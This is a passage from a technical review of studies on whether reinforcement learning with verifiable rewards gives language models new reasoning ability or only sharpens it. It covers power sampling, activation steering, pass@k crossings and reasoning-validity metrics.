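Karan and Du compared the method with models they trained on mathematics problems using GRPO. They tested on MATH-500, HumanEval (the 164 programming problems from the Codex study) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

| Base model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
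| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 27.8% | 30.3% | 31.8% | 35.4% |

On MATH-500, power sampling recovered about 87% of the GRPO gain for both models. Much of that came from lowering the temperature. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, lowering the temperature alone added 19.4 points, and power sampling added another 5.8. Measured from the low-temperature score, GRPO's gain falls to 9.5 points, and power sampling recovers 61% of it.

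Even with the low-temperature baseline, the source of the points is unclear. The 49.6% is almost the same as the disputed base score in *Spurious Rewards*, whose GRPO code Karan and Du used, so a better test setup might have recovered some of the same points as power sampling.

The most dramatic result is the least informative about RLVR. On HumanEval, the instruction-tuned Phi-3.5-mini scored 73.2% with power sampling and 13.4% after GRPO. But GRPO had lowered its HumanEval score from 21.3% and barely changed its MATH-500 score, so there was hardly any gain to match.

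Each round of power sampling rewrites half the text so far on average, so with N rounds per block, blocks of B tokens and a final length of T, the model generates about N × T / (4B) times as many tokens as in ordinary sampling. For the average MATH-500 answer, that is 10 × 679 / (4 × 192), or 8.84 times as many. The extra drafts don't undermine the claim that the base model already had the ability, because power sampling uses only that model's own probabilities to choose between drafts. But they make the comparison with GRPO uneven, since the trained model generated each answer only once. Measuring what training adds at equal compute would require giving the trained model the same token budget.

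Karan and Du also report pass@k on MATH-500. When k was greater than 1, power sampling did better than GRPO, and its score converged with the base model's at the largest k. So power sampling raised first-attempt accuracy without the loss of variety they saw after GRPO.

### When the likeliest answer is not the right one

Later methods target the same p^α more efficiently. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) avoids the Markov chain and cuts the waiting time more than tenfold. *Power-SMC* (2026) generates several drafts in parallel and regularly replaces those that fit p^α poorly with copies of those that fit it well.

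Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that none of these methods gets close to p^α with a realistic amount of computation. In practice, the methods keep the most probable drafts and discard the rest. A much simpler procedure did almost as well. It generated 16 drafts of each answer at a low temperature and, every 64 tokens, kept the four most probable and copied them. On MATH-500, it brought Qwen2.5-7B to 70.0%, compared with 70.6% for *Power-SMC* and 63.1% for low temperature alone.

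Talwar and colleagues also fine-tuned models to produce answers in proportion to p^α much more accurately than samplers that use less compute. Qwen2.5-7B then collapsed into very short outputs, because every extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below one. The instruction-tuned version improved to 78.4%, three points above its low-temperature score. Some base models may therefore do better with the less accurate samplers, because p^α itself is a bad target for those models.

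Probability also predicts correctness in some comparisons but not in others. *When are likely answers right?* (Zenn and Geiping, 2026) compared eight sampling methods on six benchmarks. Within a benchmark, answers that a model gave a higher probability were usually correct more often. But switching to a method or setting that produced more probable answers did not reliably raise accuracy.

Power sampling can lower accuracy in the two-opening example. If B's three answers reach the same correct number by different routes and A's answer is wrong, ordinary sampling is right 60% of the time and power sampling only 43%. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, found that power sampling can make correct answers more common overall while making the leading wrong answer more common still. It made majority votes less accurate in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark,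 by up to 18.5 points.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, re-tested Karan and Du's procedure on newer models and recovered far less of the gain. On MATH-500, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 71.1% with ordinary sampling, 73.5% with power sampling and 84.4% after GRPO, so power sampling recovered 18% of the gain. The figures for Qwen3-8B and a 3B Llama model were 19% and 27%. The baseline explains part of the difference from Karan and Du's 87%, because Zhang and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6 throughout. It can't explain all of it, since Karan and Du's procedure still recovered 61% and 70% when measured from their low-temperature scores. The models and training runs also differed.

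On AIME problems, which need longer answers, power sampling was no better overall than always taking the most likely token. The share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and more responses ended in repetition. These failures suggest that the sampler worked poorly on long texts, so they don't show that the base model lacked the ability to solve the problems.

### Borrowing tokens from the trained model

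Zhang and colleagues then used the trained model directly to choose some of the tokens. At each step, they compared the most likely next token under the base and trained versions of Qwen3-4B. If the two tokens matched, they sampled from the base model as usual. Otherwise, they used the trained model's choice. The table shows results for this and several weaker interventions on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025.

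| Change to the base model | Pass@1 | Share of the GRPO gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 0% |
| Start with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| Start with "Alright", then use the base model's own top token at disagreements | 14.7% | 51% |
| Use the trained model's token at disagreements | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| Insert "Wait" at fixed trigger points | 4.5% | below the base score |
| Full GRPO training | 19.3% | 100% |

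The 90.5% result shows that the useful differences are concentrated in a small share of tokens, but it doesn't show that the base model could have found them alone. The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, but the responses averaged 6,217 tokens, so it chose about 250 in each, enough to set a plan or correct a mistake. In successful responses to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts, Zhang and colleagues found that three quarters of the replacements changed ordinary wording, but 202 of 9,099 changed a number.

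The word "Alright" carries almost no information about any particular problem, so it is better evidence of ability the base model already had. It was taken from the trained model, which nearly always opens with it. The 35% figure is rough, though, since extending the opening to "Alright, I" gave only 11.6%, and the base model's score varied between about 8.2% and 10.3% from run to run.

### Steering towards kinds of reasoning

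Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, used the trained model to select the kind of reasoning step and the base model to generate the text. They identified the kinds of step with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a list of directions, or features, using only a few at a time. People can often recognise what a feature responds to by reading the text that activates it most. Venhoff and colleagues used only 5 to 15 features per model, to capture broad operations such as checking a result or setting a subgoal.

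For each feature, they trained a steering vector, a set of numbers to add to the base model's activations. They trained each vector to push the base model towards the trained model's next token wherever the two models disagreed. During the test, both models again read the same text. At each disagreement, the autoencoder used the trained model's activations to identify the kind of step, and the program added the matching vector to the base model's activations. The base model then produced the token.

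For four models that had gone through RLVR without distillation, from the Open-Reasoner-Zero project, steering closed about 76% of the gap between base and trained scores on three mathematics tests. For four distilled models, it closed 11%. At 32B parameters, the MATH-500 scores were:

| Training method | Base model | Steered base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% |
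| Distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% |

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RLVR mainly teaches a model when to use the kinds of reasoning it already has, while distillation also changes which kinds the model has.

This method relies heavily on the trained model, which supplies the training signal for the vectors and the timing of every intervention. Access to a stronger model is not enough to produce the match, though, because the distilled models supplied the same kinds of information with worse results. At 32B, the program steered about 23% of tokens for the distilled model, compared with 12% for the RLVR model, but recovered much less of the distilled model's gap. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their way of training vectors may suit distilled models less well.

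The choice of vector also mattered. In two of the RLVR pairs, steering with a randomly chosen kind of step reduced recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28%. Steering in random directions at the same strength pushed scores below the base model's.

The base scores are a weaker part of the evidence, because the 32B base model scored 69.5% on GSM8K, below the 7B model's 71.5%. A larger model from the same family should do better, so the prompt or the decoding probably lowered its score. Steering may have recovered some points that worked examples in the prompt would also have recovered. Unreadable answer boxes are unlikely to be the problem, because a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the answers.

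### Steering towards a format

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, also steered with a sparse autoencoder, but without using the trained model during generation. They followed the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B through 600 steps of GRPO, saving 13 checkpoints including the starting point.

Separately trained autoencoders number their features arbitrarily, so feature 50 at one checkpoint is unrelated to feature 50 at the next. Du and colleagues avoided this by training one autoencoder on activations pooled from all the checkpoints, then freezing it and applying it to each checkpoint. Each of the 12,288 features in this shared dictionary represents the same direction throughout training, so a change in its average activation shows how far RLVR strengthened or weakened it.

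Only about ten features changed substantially. The ones that grew responded to arithmetic operators, the edges of typeset formulas, paragraph breaks and the start of new steps. The ones that shrank responded to the objects and units in a problem, or to connecting text. About 86% of the growth came in the first 50 training steps.

Du and colleagues added the strengthened directions to the starting model's activations and measured the results under strict and lenient scoring. The last column gives the share of responses that put an answer, right or wrong, in the required wrapper.

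| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Answer in the wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLVR | 0.050 | 0.275 | 0.092 |
| Steered | 0.192 | 0.333 | 0.600 |
| After RLVR | 0.175 | 0.308 | 0.533 |

This is mostly a format gain. Steering matched the trained model's strict score by making the starting model wrap its answers. The error ranges imply a test of 120 questions, so the increase in the lenient score from 0.275 to 0.333 is seven more correct answers, which could easily be due to chance. According to the paper's summary, steering recovered around 80% of the gain, but the steered model's strict score here was slightly higher than the trained model's. The steering strength was the best of four tried on the same test, which would tend to inflate the steered model's score.

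Longer training added more than format. After 2,000 further steps at a constant learning rate, lenient accuracy rose from the starting model's 0.300 in that test to 0.408, and strict accuracy rose from 0.050 to 0.408. By Chang and colleagues' split, 25.0 of the 35.8 points gained in strict accuracy came from closing the strict–lenient gap and 10.8 from the rise in lenient accuracy. If the test again had 120 questions, the lenient gain is 13 more correct answers, which suggests a real improvement but doesn't establish one.

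The lenient gain may itself be sharpening. In a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Du and colleagues found 29 GSM8K problems that the trained model got right but the base model got wrong when it always took the most likely token. The base model solved each of the 29 at least once in 64 samples, with an average success rate of 23.5%.

Steering was much less effective for arithmetic than for format. Du and colleagues identified features that the trained model needed for calculation. Removing them lowered its lenient GSM8K score from 0.358 to 0.242, while removing formatting features had almost no effect. But strengthening the calculation features in the starting model added at most 6 points, compared with about 34 from RLVR. The trained model kept these features active throughout an answer, whereas in the starting model they faded, and steering by a fixed amount did not reproduce the sustained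 activity.

Prompting a base model with worked examples gives a comparison that uses nothing from the trained model. In tests by Du and colleagues, the examples raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K from 39.6% to 74.8%, compared with 76.0% after RLVR. On the harder MATH-500, they raised it from 36.0% to 45.2%, compared with 61.4% after RLVR. A prompt could therefore replace nearly all of the RLVR gain on GSM8K and about a third of it on MATH-500.

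### Looking for change inside the model

Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, tested whether RLVR changes how a model represents mistakes in reasoning. They compared 13 checkpoints of the instruction-tuned OLMo-2-1B on GSM8K, from step 200 to step 2,600 of RLVR, without steering any of them.

First-attempt accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3% over those steps. Coverage within 256 attempts rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, a difference of three problems on a subset of 128. Bangera and Gupta take the high coverage as proof that the knowledge was already there, but the first checkpoint had already been trained for 200 steps, so the coverage shows only that the knowledge was there by then.

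They planted mistakes in correct solutions, for example by adding 3 to a number, and trained simple classifiers to detect them from the model's activations. They scored the classifiers by AUROC, the probability of ranking a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. For the added 3, AUROC stayed between 0.798 and 0.840 at all 13 checkpoints, with no clear trend. Another classifier, trained to tell early checkpoints from late ones, reached 0.93 at the final answer token but was close to guessing at the reasoning steps.

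So the change they could detect was in how the model produces its answer, which fits Du and colleagues' finding that features near the output changed most. But a classifier can show that information about an error is present without showing whether the model uses it, so this test would miss any improvement in how the model acts on the same signal. The signal also had little room to get clearer, since with more examples the classifiers reached 0.983 in the model's middle layers.

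Bangera and Gupta's measurements also leave out the first 200 steps. In Du and colleagues' run, most of the growth in formatting features was over by step 50. If OLMo-2 changed at a similar pace, its largest internal changes came before the first measurement.

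## Comparing base and trained models over hundreds of attempts

Bangera and Gupta used coverage within 256 attempts to support a study of a model's internal signals. In April 2025, Yue and colleagues had already made coverage their main test of what RLVR adds. They reported that base models solve more questions than their trained versions when both get enough attempts. They concluded that RLVR makes correct answers more frequent but does not give a model new reasoning abilities.

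### Models, tests and prompts

Yue and colleagues compared public pairs of models in mathematics and code, and trained a model of their own for problems with images.

| Subject | Base models | Trained versions | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5 (7B, 14B, 32B), Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | SimpleRL-Zoo, Oat-Zero, DAPO | GSM8K, MATH-500, Minerva, Olympiad, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 |
| Code | Instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, R1-Distill 14B | Code-R1, DeepCoder | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
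| Problems with images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Their own run | MathVista, MathVision |

These are open models from 2024 and early 2025 with at most 32 billion parameters, so the results describe the open training recipes of that period, not how today's leading models are trained.

Yue and colleagues sampled both models in each pair at a temperature of 0.6, mostly with a limit of 16,384 tokens. They took 128 samples per question on most of the larger mathematics sets and 1,024 on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023.

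The base models received no worked examples, because examples might help a model reason. Both the base and trained models received either the prompt used in training or the benchmark's default prompt. Base models often responded with unformatted text or nonsense, which lowered their first-attempt scores. Qwen2.5-7B scored 34.5% on MATH-500 at k = 1, far below the 64.6% that Hochlehnert and colleagues measured with settings chosen for the model, but it solved 96.2% of the questions over 256 attempts. The prompts therefore exaggerate the gain from training at k = 1. At large k, the base models outscored the trained models, even though the prompts can only have lowered the base models' scores.

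### How two curves cross

Suppose a base model solves each of ten questions 10% of the time. After training, it solves six of them 90% of the time and never solves the other four. The trained model's pass@k is then 0.6 × (1 − 0.1^k), compared with 1 − 0.9^k for the base model.

| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 54.0% |
| 4 | 34.4% | 60.0% |
| 8 | 57.0% | 60.0% |
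| 9 | 61.3% | 60.0% |
| 16 | 81.5% | 60.0% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 60.0% |

The trained model is more than five times as accurate on the first attempt, but the base model overtakes it when both get nine attempts. The trained model's curve is almost flat because repeated attempts add little once a model is reliable. Yu shows that if a model fails a question with probability δ, making k attempts instead of one raises its chance of success by δ − δ^k, which is never more than δ. The trained model therefore gains at most 10 points on each of the six questions it solves 90% of the time, and nothing on the other four.

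### The measured curves

On the mathematics tests, the trained models led at k = 1, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. The base model's lead was sometimes large. On Minerva, a test with many physics problems, the 32B base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the questions at k = 128. On AIME 2024, Oat-Zero and DAPO led by up to almost 30 percentage points at k = 1, and their base models still overtook them. Results on code and on problems with images followed the same pattern.

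Public models differ in their training data and settings, so Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves with each of six reinforcement learning algorithms. They trained on 2,000 competition problems from the Omni-MATH collection and tested on another 821 and on MATH-500. They continued the GRPO run for longer than they needed to compare the six algorithms.

| Model | Omni-MATH test, pass@1 | Omni-MATH test, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
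|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| PPO | 26.8% | 69.2% | 75.2% | 97.2% |
| ReMax | 23.8% | 67.5% | 73.5% | 96.6% |
| RLOO | 28.1% | 69.2% | 75.0% | 97.4% |
| Reinforce++ | 28.0% | 69.7% | 75.4% | 96.8% |
| DAPO | 26.5% | 67.0% | 75.6% | 96.4% |
| GRPO, step 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| GRPO, step 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| GRPO, step 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

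These results are more mixed than the paper's summary that base models consistently win at large k. In the comparison of the six algorithms, every trained model covered slightly more of MATH-500 than the base model, and three matched or slightly beat it on Omni-MATH. Coverage fell clearly only as the GRPO run went on. By step 450, it was 5.2 points (about 43 questions) below the base model's on Omni-MATH, while first-attempt accuracy was still rising.

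Yue and colleagues use the same scores to calculate a sampling-efficiency gap, the base model's pass@256 minus the trained model's pass@1. For GRPO at step 150, the gap is 69.1 − 25.1 = 44.0 points. It was above 40 points for all six algorithms and varied little among them. If the base model's coverage is a real ceiling, a perfect sharpening method could more than double first-attempt accuracy without teaching the model anything new. But pass@256 also counts lucky guesses, which no method could or should make reliable, so the room for improvement is smaller than the gap.

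### Does the base model already produce the trained model's answers?

A trained model can solve fewer questions in total and still solve some new ones, so Yue and colleagues compared which questions each model solved. On AIME 2024, the 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 questions at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of LiveCodeBench problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had not solved.

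They then tested whether the base model would plausibly write the trained model's solutions, using perplexity. For a response of T tokens, perplexity is

exp(−(1/T) × Σ log P(token | question and earlier tokens))

The sum runs over all the tokens in the response. A perplexity of 1 means the model gave every token a probability of 1, and higher values mean the text was less predictable under the model. Yue and colleagues picked two AIME 2024 problems at random and had the base and trained models write 16 responses to each. The base model's perplexity on the trained model's responses matched the lower part of the range for its own responses, so the trained model wrote text that was already likely under the base model.

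Two problems are a very small sample, and perplexity is poor at detecting rare but decisive steps because it averages over all tokens. Suppose the base model gives one token in a 1,000-token solution a probability of 1 in 10,000. If that token were certain instead, the perplexity would be less than 1% lower, but the model would be 10,000 times more likely to write the solution. This matters because base and trained models can differ mainly in a few tokens. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, replacing about 4% of the base model's tokens recovered most of the gain from GRPO.

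The contrast with distillation is stronger evidence. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with Oat-Zero, an RLVR-trained version of it, and with a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The distilled model stayed well above the base model across the whole pass@k curve. Pass@k can therefore detect expanded coverage, so the lack of any detected expansion for Oat-Zero is informative. But the distilled model learned from the outputs of a far stronger model, while Oat-Zero had only its own attempts and an answer key. The comparison therefore doesn't show that reinforcement learning could never expand coverage.

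### Which crossings are larger than chance

Two noisy curves that are nearly level at large k often cross by chance. The points on a pass@k curve also come from the same samples, so several consecutive points where one model trails are hardly more convincing than one. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, addressed both problems by calculating the difference between the two models on the same questions, with an uncertainty band that covers all values of k at once. Yang counted a crossing as supported only if the band was entirely above zero at some k and entirely below zero at a larger k.

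Yang re-tested nine public models, including four SimpleRL-Zoo models that Yue and colleagues had used, on 1,000 mathematics problems. All four visibly fell behind their base models at some k between 25 and 74. Only the 7B Qwen model met the criterion, by less than a tenth of a point, and it no longer did after correction for multiple testing.

The re-test does not refute the original finding. Its problems came from MATH-500 and another project's training set, so it did not directly test the 9-point lead on Minerva. It also had little power to detect small losses. For one of the other models, ProRL, Yang estimated a 21% chance of detecting a loss as large as the data suggested. Adding questions would help much more than adding attempts per question, because the loss comes from a few questions and a small test contains too few of them.

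The token limit also changed the result. DeepScaleR starts from the distilled 1.5B model, whose answers are long, and a solution that the limit cuts off counts as wrong.

| Token limit | Cut off, base model | Cut off, DeepScaleR | DeepScaleR's lead at k = 1 | Crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | 19.1 points | none |
| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | 8.3 | visible, not supported |
| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | 7.6 | supported |

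The first-attempt gain at the loosest limit was less than half the gain at the tightest. A limit that cuts off more of the base model's answers than the trained model's makes RLVR look better, and it can hide a crossing completely.

Yang's cleanest test used a 32,768-token limit and 1,060 competition problems that did not overlap with DeepScaleR's training set. The two 1.5B models shared one distilled base model, and the two 7B models shared another.

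| Trained model | Lead at k = 1 | Lead at k = 128 | Crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, 1.5B | +7.6 points | −2.0 | supported |
| ProRL, 1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | supported |
| AceReason, 7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | none |
| Skywork-OR1, 7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | not supported |

Some trained models do fall behind their base models over hundreds of attempts, but the losses are much smaller than the gains on the first attempt. Yang traced the losses to the 2% to 3% of questions on which the trained model had settled on one wrong answer. More than 99% of the responses to these questions ended normally with a boxed answer, so neither the token limit nor the format caused the losses.

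Other recent results are also mixed. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-14B raised pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. On a 30-question test, that drop would be one question, from 20 solved to 19. In *CurveRL* (2026), GRPO lost coverage relative to two Qwen3 base models to varying degrees, but a method that weights questions differently beat the base models in 9 of 10 comparisons. According to *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning after SFT raised pass@1 on GSM8K and lowered pass@32, while reinforcement learning applied directly to the same pretraining checkpoint raised both. Losing coverage seems to be a common result of particular recipes rather than an unavoidable effect of rewarding correct answers.

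### What a crossing leaves open

Training may have added some new ability even when a crossing is well supported, because pass@k combines gains and losses across questions. In the ten-question example, if the base model could never solve one of the six questions that the trained model solves 90% of the time, it would still lead by 90% to 60% at k = 64. The curves would still cross, even though training had made one question solvable. Detecting such a gain requires comparing the models' results on each question.

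A base model that fails a question at every attempt might still solve it with more attempts. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, ICLR 2026) proposes replacing pass@k with an estimate of the success rate and its uncertainty. Its Bayesian method starts from a prior, a distribution of plausible success rates before any testing, and updates it with the results. With a uniform prior and c correct answers in n attempts, the estimate is (c + 1)/(n + 2). For a question with no success in 256 attempts, the estimate is 0.4%, and there is a 95% probability that the true rate is below about 1.2%. At a rate of 1%, which is within that range, the model would probably solve the question within another 256 attempts.

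In simulations and on recent competition problems, the method gave stable rankings of models with far fewer samples than pass@k needed. It can also handle more than two outcomes, so a tester could count unreadable answers separately from wrong ones. It is a better way to measure success rates, but it does not replace a measure of coverage. With a uniform prior, it ranks models exactly as average accuracy does. In the ten-question example, it would put the trained model far ahead, and the tester would find the four lost questions only by looking at each question's estimate.

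Lost variety can also make a trained model look less capable than it is. Zhang and colleagues tested their trained Qwen3-4B on 120 AIME problems at three temperatures, and its best pass@256 was 61.4%, at the middle temperature. They got 67.5% by sampling from the base model and using the trained model's token wherever the two disagreed. The trained model's token choices were therefore compatible with solving more problems than its own sampling did, although the extra solutions may have come from the base model's abilities.

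Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's sampling temperature until its outputs were as random as the base model's. Its coverage improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so the loss of randomness explains only part of the difference in coverage.

Using more than one temperature can also change the comparison. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) compared Qwen3-4B with a version given further reinforcement learning. On AIME 2025, the starting model never quite matched the trained version when it drew more samples at one temperature, but it did when the samples were spread over several temperatures. The choice of temperature does not always matter so much. *Control-Diverse Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that methods ranked in the same order at all four temperatures it tested, on hard mathematics problems and on code.

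The opening of the response can matter even more. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) tested Qwen3-14B-Base with and without the cue "Alright," at the start of its response. On AIME 2024, the cue raised pass@1 from 10.1% to 30.0% and pass@16 from 37.9% to 61.5%. If a trained model had a pass@16 of 50%, training would seem to have expanded coverage when compared with the base model without the cue, but narrowed it when compared with the base model with the cue. On MATH-500, where coverage was already high, the cue raised pass@16 by only 2.9 points.

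### Right answers from wrong reasoning

The strongest objection to the crossing is that some mathematics tests check only the final answer, which a model can guess. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked one at random each time would have a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. A language model can do better by avoiding implausible numbers. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that many of the base models' late successes are lucky guesses.

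Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if both the final answer and the chain of thought are correct. If d of n samples meet that condition, the estimate for a question is

CoT-Pass@K = 1 − C(n−d, K) / C(n, K)

This is the usual pass@k formula with d in place of the number of correct answers. If a model gives the right answer in three of 1,024 samples, but with faulty reasoning each time, its pass@1024 is 100% and its CoT-Pass@1024 is 0%.

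Wen and colleagues had a language model judge the solutions because there were too many to read by hand. They used an 8B Qwen3 model distilled from a later version of DeepSeek-R1. It judged each solution several times, and they reported the results under three rules, accepting a solution if any, most or all of the verdicts were favourable.

One comparison used Qwen2.5-32B and DAPO-Qwen-32B, which was trained from it with RLVR. By ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained one and in places passed it, as Yue and colleagues had found. By CoT-Pass@K, the trained model kept a clear lead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every K up to 1,024. The lead was especially large on the 2025 questions, which appeared after the base model's training data ended. The two models differed little on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, since the base model soon found valid solutions. The trained model showed no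 improvement on Minerva, perhaps because DAPO's training used only mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

The AIME results are good evidence that base coverage can be inflated, and that RLVR can widen the range of questions a model solves by valid reasoning within 1,024 attempts. But they come from one pair of models and two sets of 30 questions, and they depend on a grader whose mistakes add up over many samples. Suppose a base model reaches the right answer 20 times by faulty reasoning, and the grader wrongly accepts 5% of such solutions. There is a 64% chance that it accepts at least one, which is enough for the question to count as solved. A grader that is too strict would lower coverage instead, and would lower the base model's more if it rejected terse but sound solutions. The three rules show how much the results depend on the grader's inconsistency, but not whether it is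 consistently biased.

### Why rewarding answers can improve reasoning

Wen and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain how a reward for answers alone can favour valid reasoning. It rests on two assumptions:

- A valid chain of thought leads to the right answer more often than an invalid one. If the probabilities are α and β, then α > β.
- The group of answers to each question is large enough for GRPO's average and standard deviation to be stable, and the answers do not all get the same reward.

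Let p be the share of answers with valid reasoning. The average reward is then μ = pα + (1 − p)β. GRPO subtracts μ from each reward and divides by the standard deviation σ, so the expected values are

valid reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ

invalid reasoning: −p(α − β)/σ

Whenever α > β, the expected value is positive for valid reasoning and negative for invalid reasoning, so on average the update makes valid reasoning more likely. For example, if 20% of answers have valid reasoning, and valid reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time while invalid reasoning does so 10% of the time, then μ is 0.26 and σ is about 0.44. The expected value is then about +1.46 for valid reasoning and −0.36 for invalid reasoning.

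This is an average, and training still rewards lucky answers. In the example, any correct answer gets about +1.69, whatever the reasoning behind it. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that training can reinforce faulty reasoning where their first assumption fails. When they repeated the DAPO training, the model after 180 steps answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, but a substantial share of those correct answers still came with flawed reasoning.

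The theorem also doesn't settle whether RLVR creates new ability. If p, the model's chance of reasoning validly about a question, is zero, there is no valid reasoning to reinforce. If p is small but positive, raising it is sharpening, because the model could already reason validly some of the time. The theorem explains why sharpening should favour sound solutions over lucky ones. Both sides of the dispute could accept that, so the evidence that RLVR creates new ability has to come from the AIME curves.

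In the 2026 version of the paper, Wen and colleagues more cautiously write that some trained models, rather than trained models in general, fail to improve on pass@k. They conclude in the revised abstract that RLVR can extend the reasoning boundary, their term for coverage.

### Hand-checked solutions and code

Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection that correct answers might be lucky guesses, so they read some of the solutions themselves. They chose questions that a model had solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts, where lucky guesses are most likely to matter, and looked for at least one valid chain of thought. For AIME 2024, they first removed questions that the base model could occasionally guess without writing any reasoning, leaving 18 questions.

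| Test | Base model: questions with a valid solution | Trained model: questions with a valid solution |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 24 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| AIME 2024, filtered | 5 of 6, plus one unclear case | 4 of 6 |
| Problems with images | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

The base models were no more dependent on luck than the trained ones, although the AIME numbers are too small to conclude much from. These checks contradict the automatic grader's results less directly than they seem to, because Yue and colleagues checked a 7B model trained with SimpleRL-Zoo's recipe, not the 32B DAPO model, and did not check the 2025 questions.

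The two teams may also have used different standards for correct reasoning. Yue and colleagues print as correct one of the base model's solutions to a problem about a grid of digits whose two rows add up to 999. Its claim that the digits in each column must add up to 9 is true, but the solution does not rule out carrying from one column to the next. Wen and colleagues require reasoning to be complete as well as accurate, so a strict grader could reject that solution.

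Code avoids most of this difficulty, because a program that passes a full set of tests is very unlikely to be a guess. Yue and colleagues found the same crossing on three code benchmarks, so lucky answers cannot be the whole explanation. But the pattern does not hold for every model. Wen and colleagues point to AceReason-Nemotron, whose developers reported a lasting lead over its base model on LiveCodeBench and concluded that the base model had probably been guessing on other tests. Yang found no supported crossing for DeepScaleR or ProRL on HumanEval+ and MBPP+ with an 8,000-token limit. When Yang cut the limit to 2,000, both fell behind their base model at every k up to 64, because the shorter limit cut off more of the trained models' answers than of the base model's.

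### Correct reasoning that the model may not use

CoT-Pass@K treats a valid chain of thought as evidence that the model reasoned its way to the answer, but a model can settle on an answer early and still write out the reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) tested how much models' answers depend on their reasoning and whether RLVR increases that dependence.

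The first measure, causal importance, compares the probability that the model gives its final answer after the full chain of thought with the probability after only part of it, averaged over every possible stopping point. A value near zero means that the answer was in effect fixed before the reasoning began. The second measure, sufficiency, tests whether the reasoning is clear enough for another model to follow. GPT-4o-mini received the chain with the answer removed and tried to work out the answer, once with the question and once without it. The chain counts as sufficient if both attempts give the same answer.

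Researchers trained the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzles and calculations. Causal importance fell for 19 of them, and sufficiency fell for 17. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

They then trained the model to answer without any reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended up low, the two kinds of training differed in final accuracy by only about 5 points on average. Where at least one measure was high, training with reasoning scored 18 points higher. So on some tasks, the score rose because of something other than the written reasoning, such as a shortcut from the question to the answer.

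The study shows that a rise in accuracy is not enough to establish better reasoning, even when the model writes out a chain of thought before each answer. It does not show that DAPO's valid AIME solutions contributed nothing to its answers, because it used small models and mostly tasks unlike competition mathematics, where solving a problem without writing out the steps is much harder. The study also suggests that the starting model matters. When the model first imitated a small number of worked solutions from a stronger one, its reasoning became more important to its answers and easier to follow during later RLVR. This was on eight tasks where both measures had been near zero. With 512 such solutions, final accuracy also rose, from about 30% to roughly 60%.

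## Following individual questions through training

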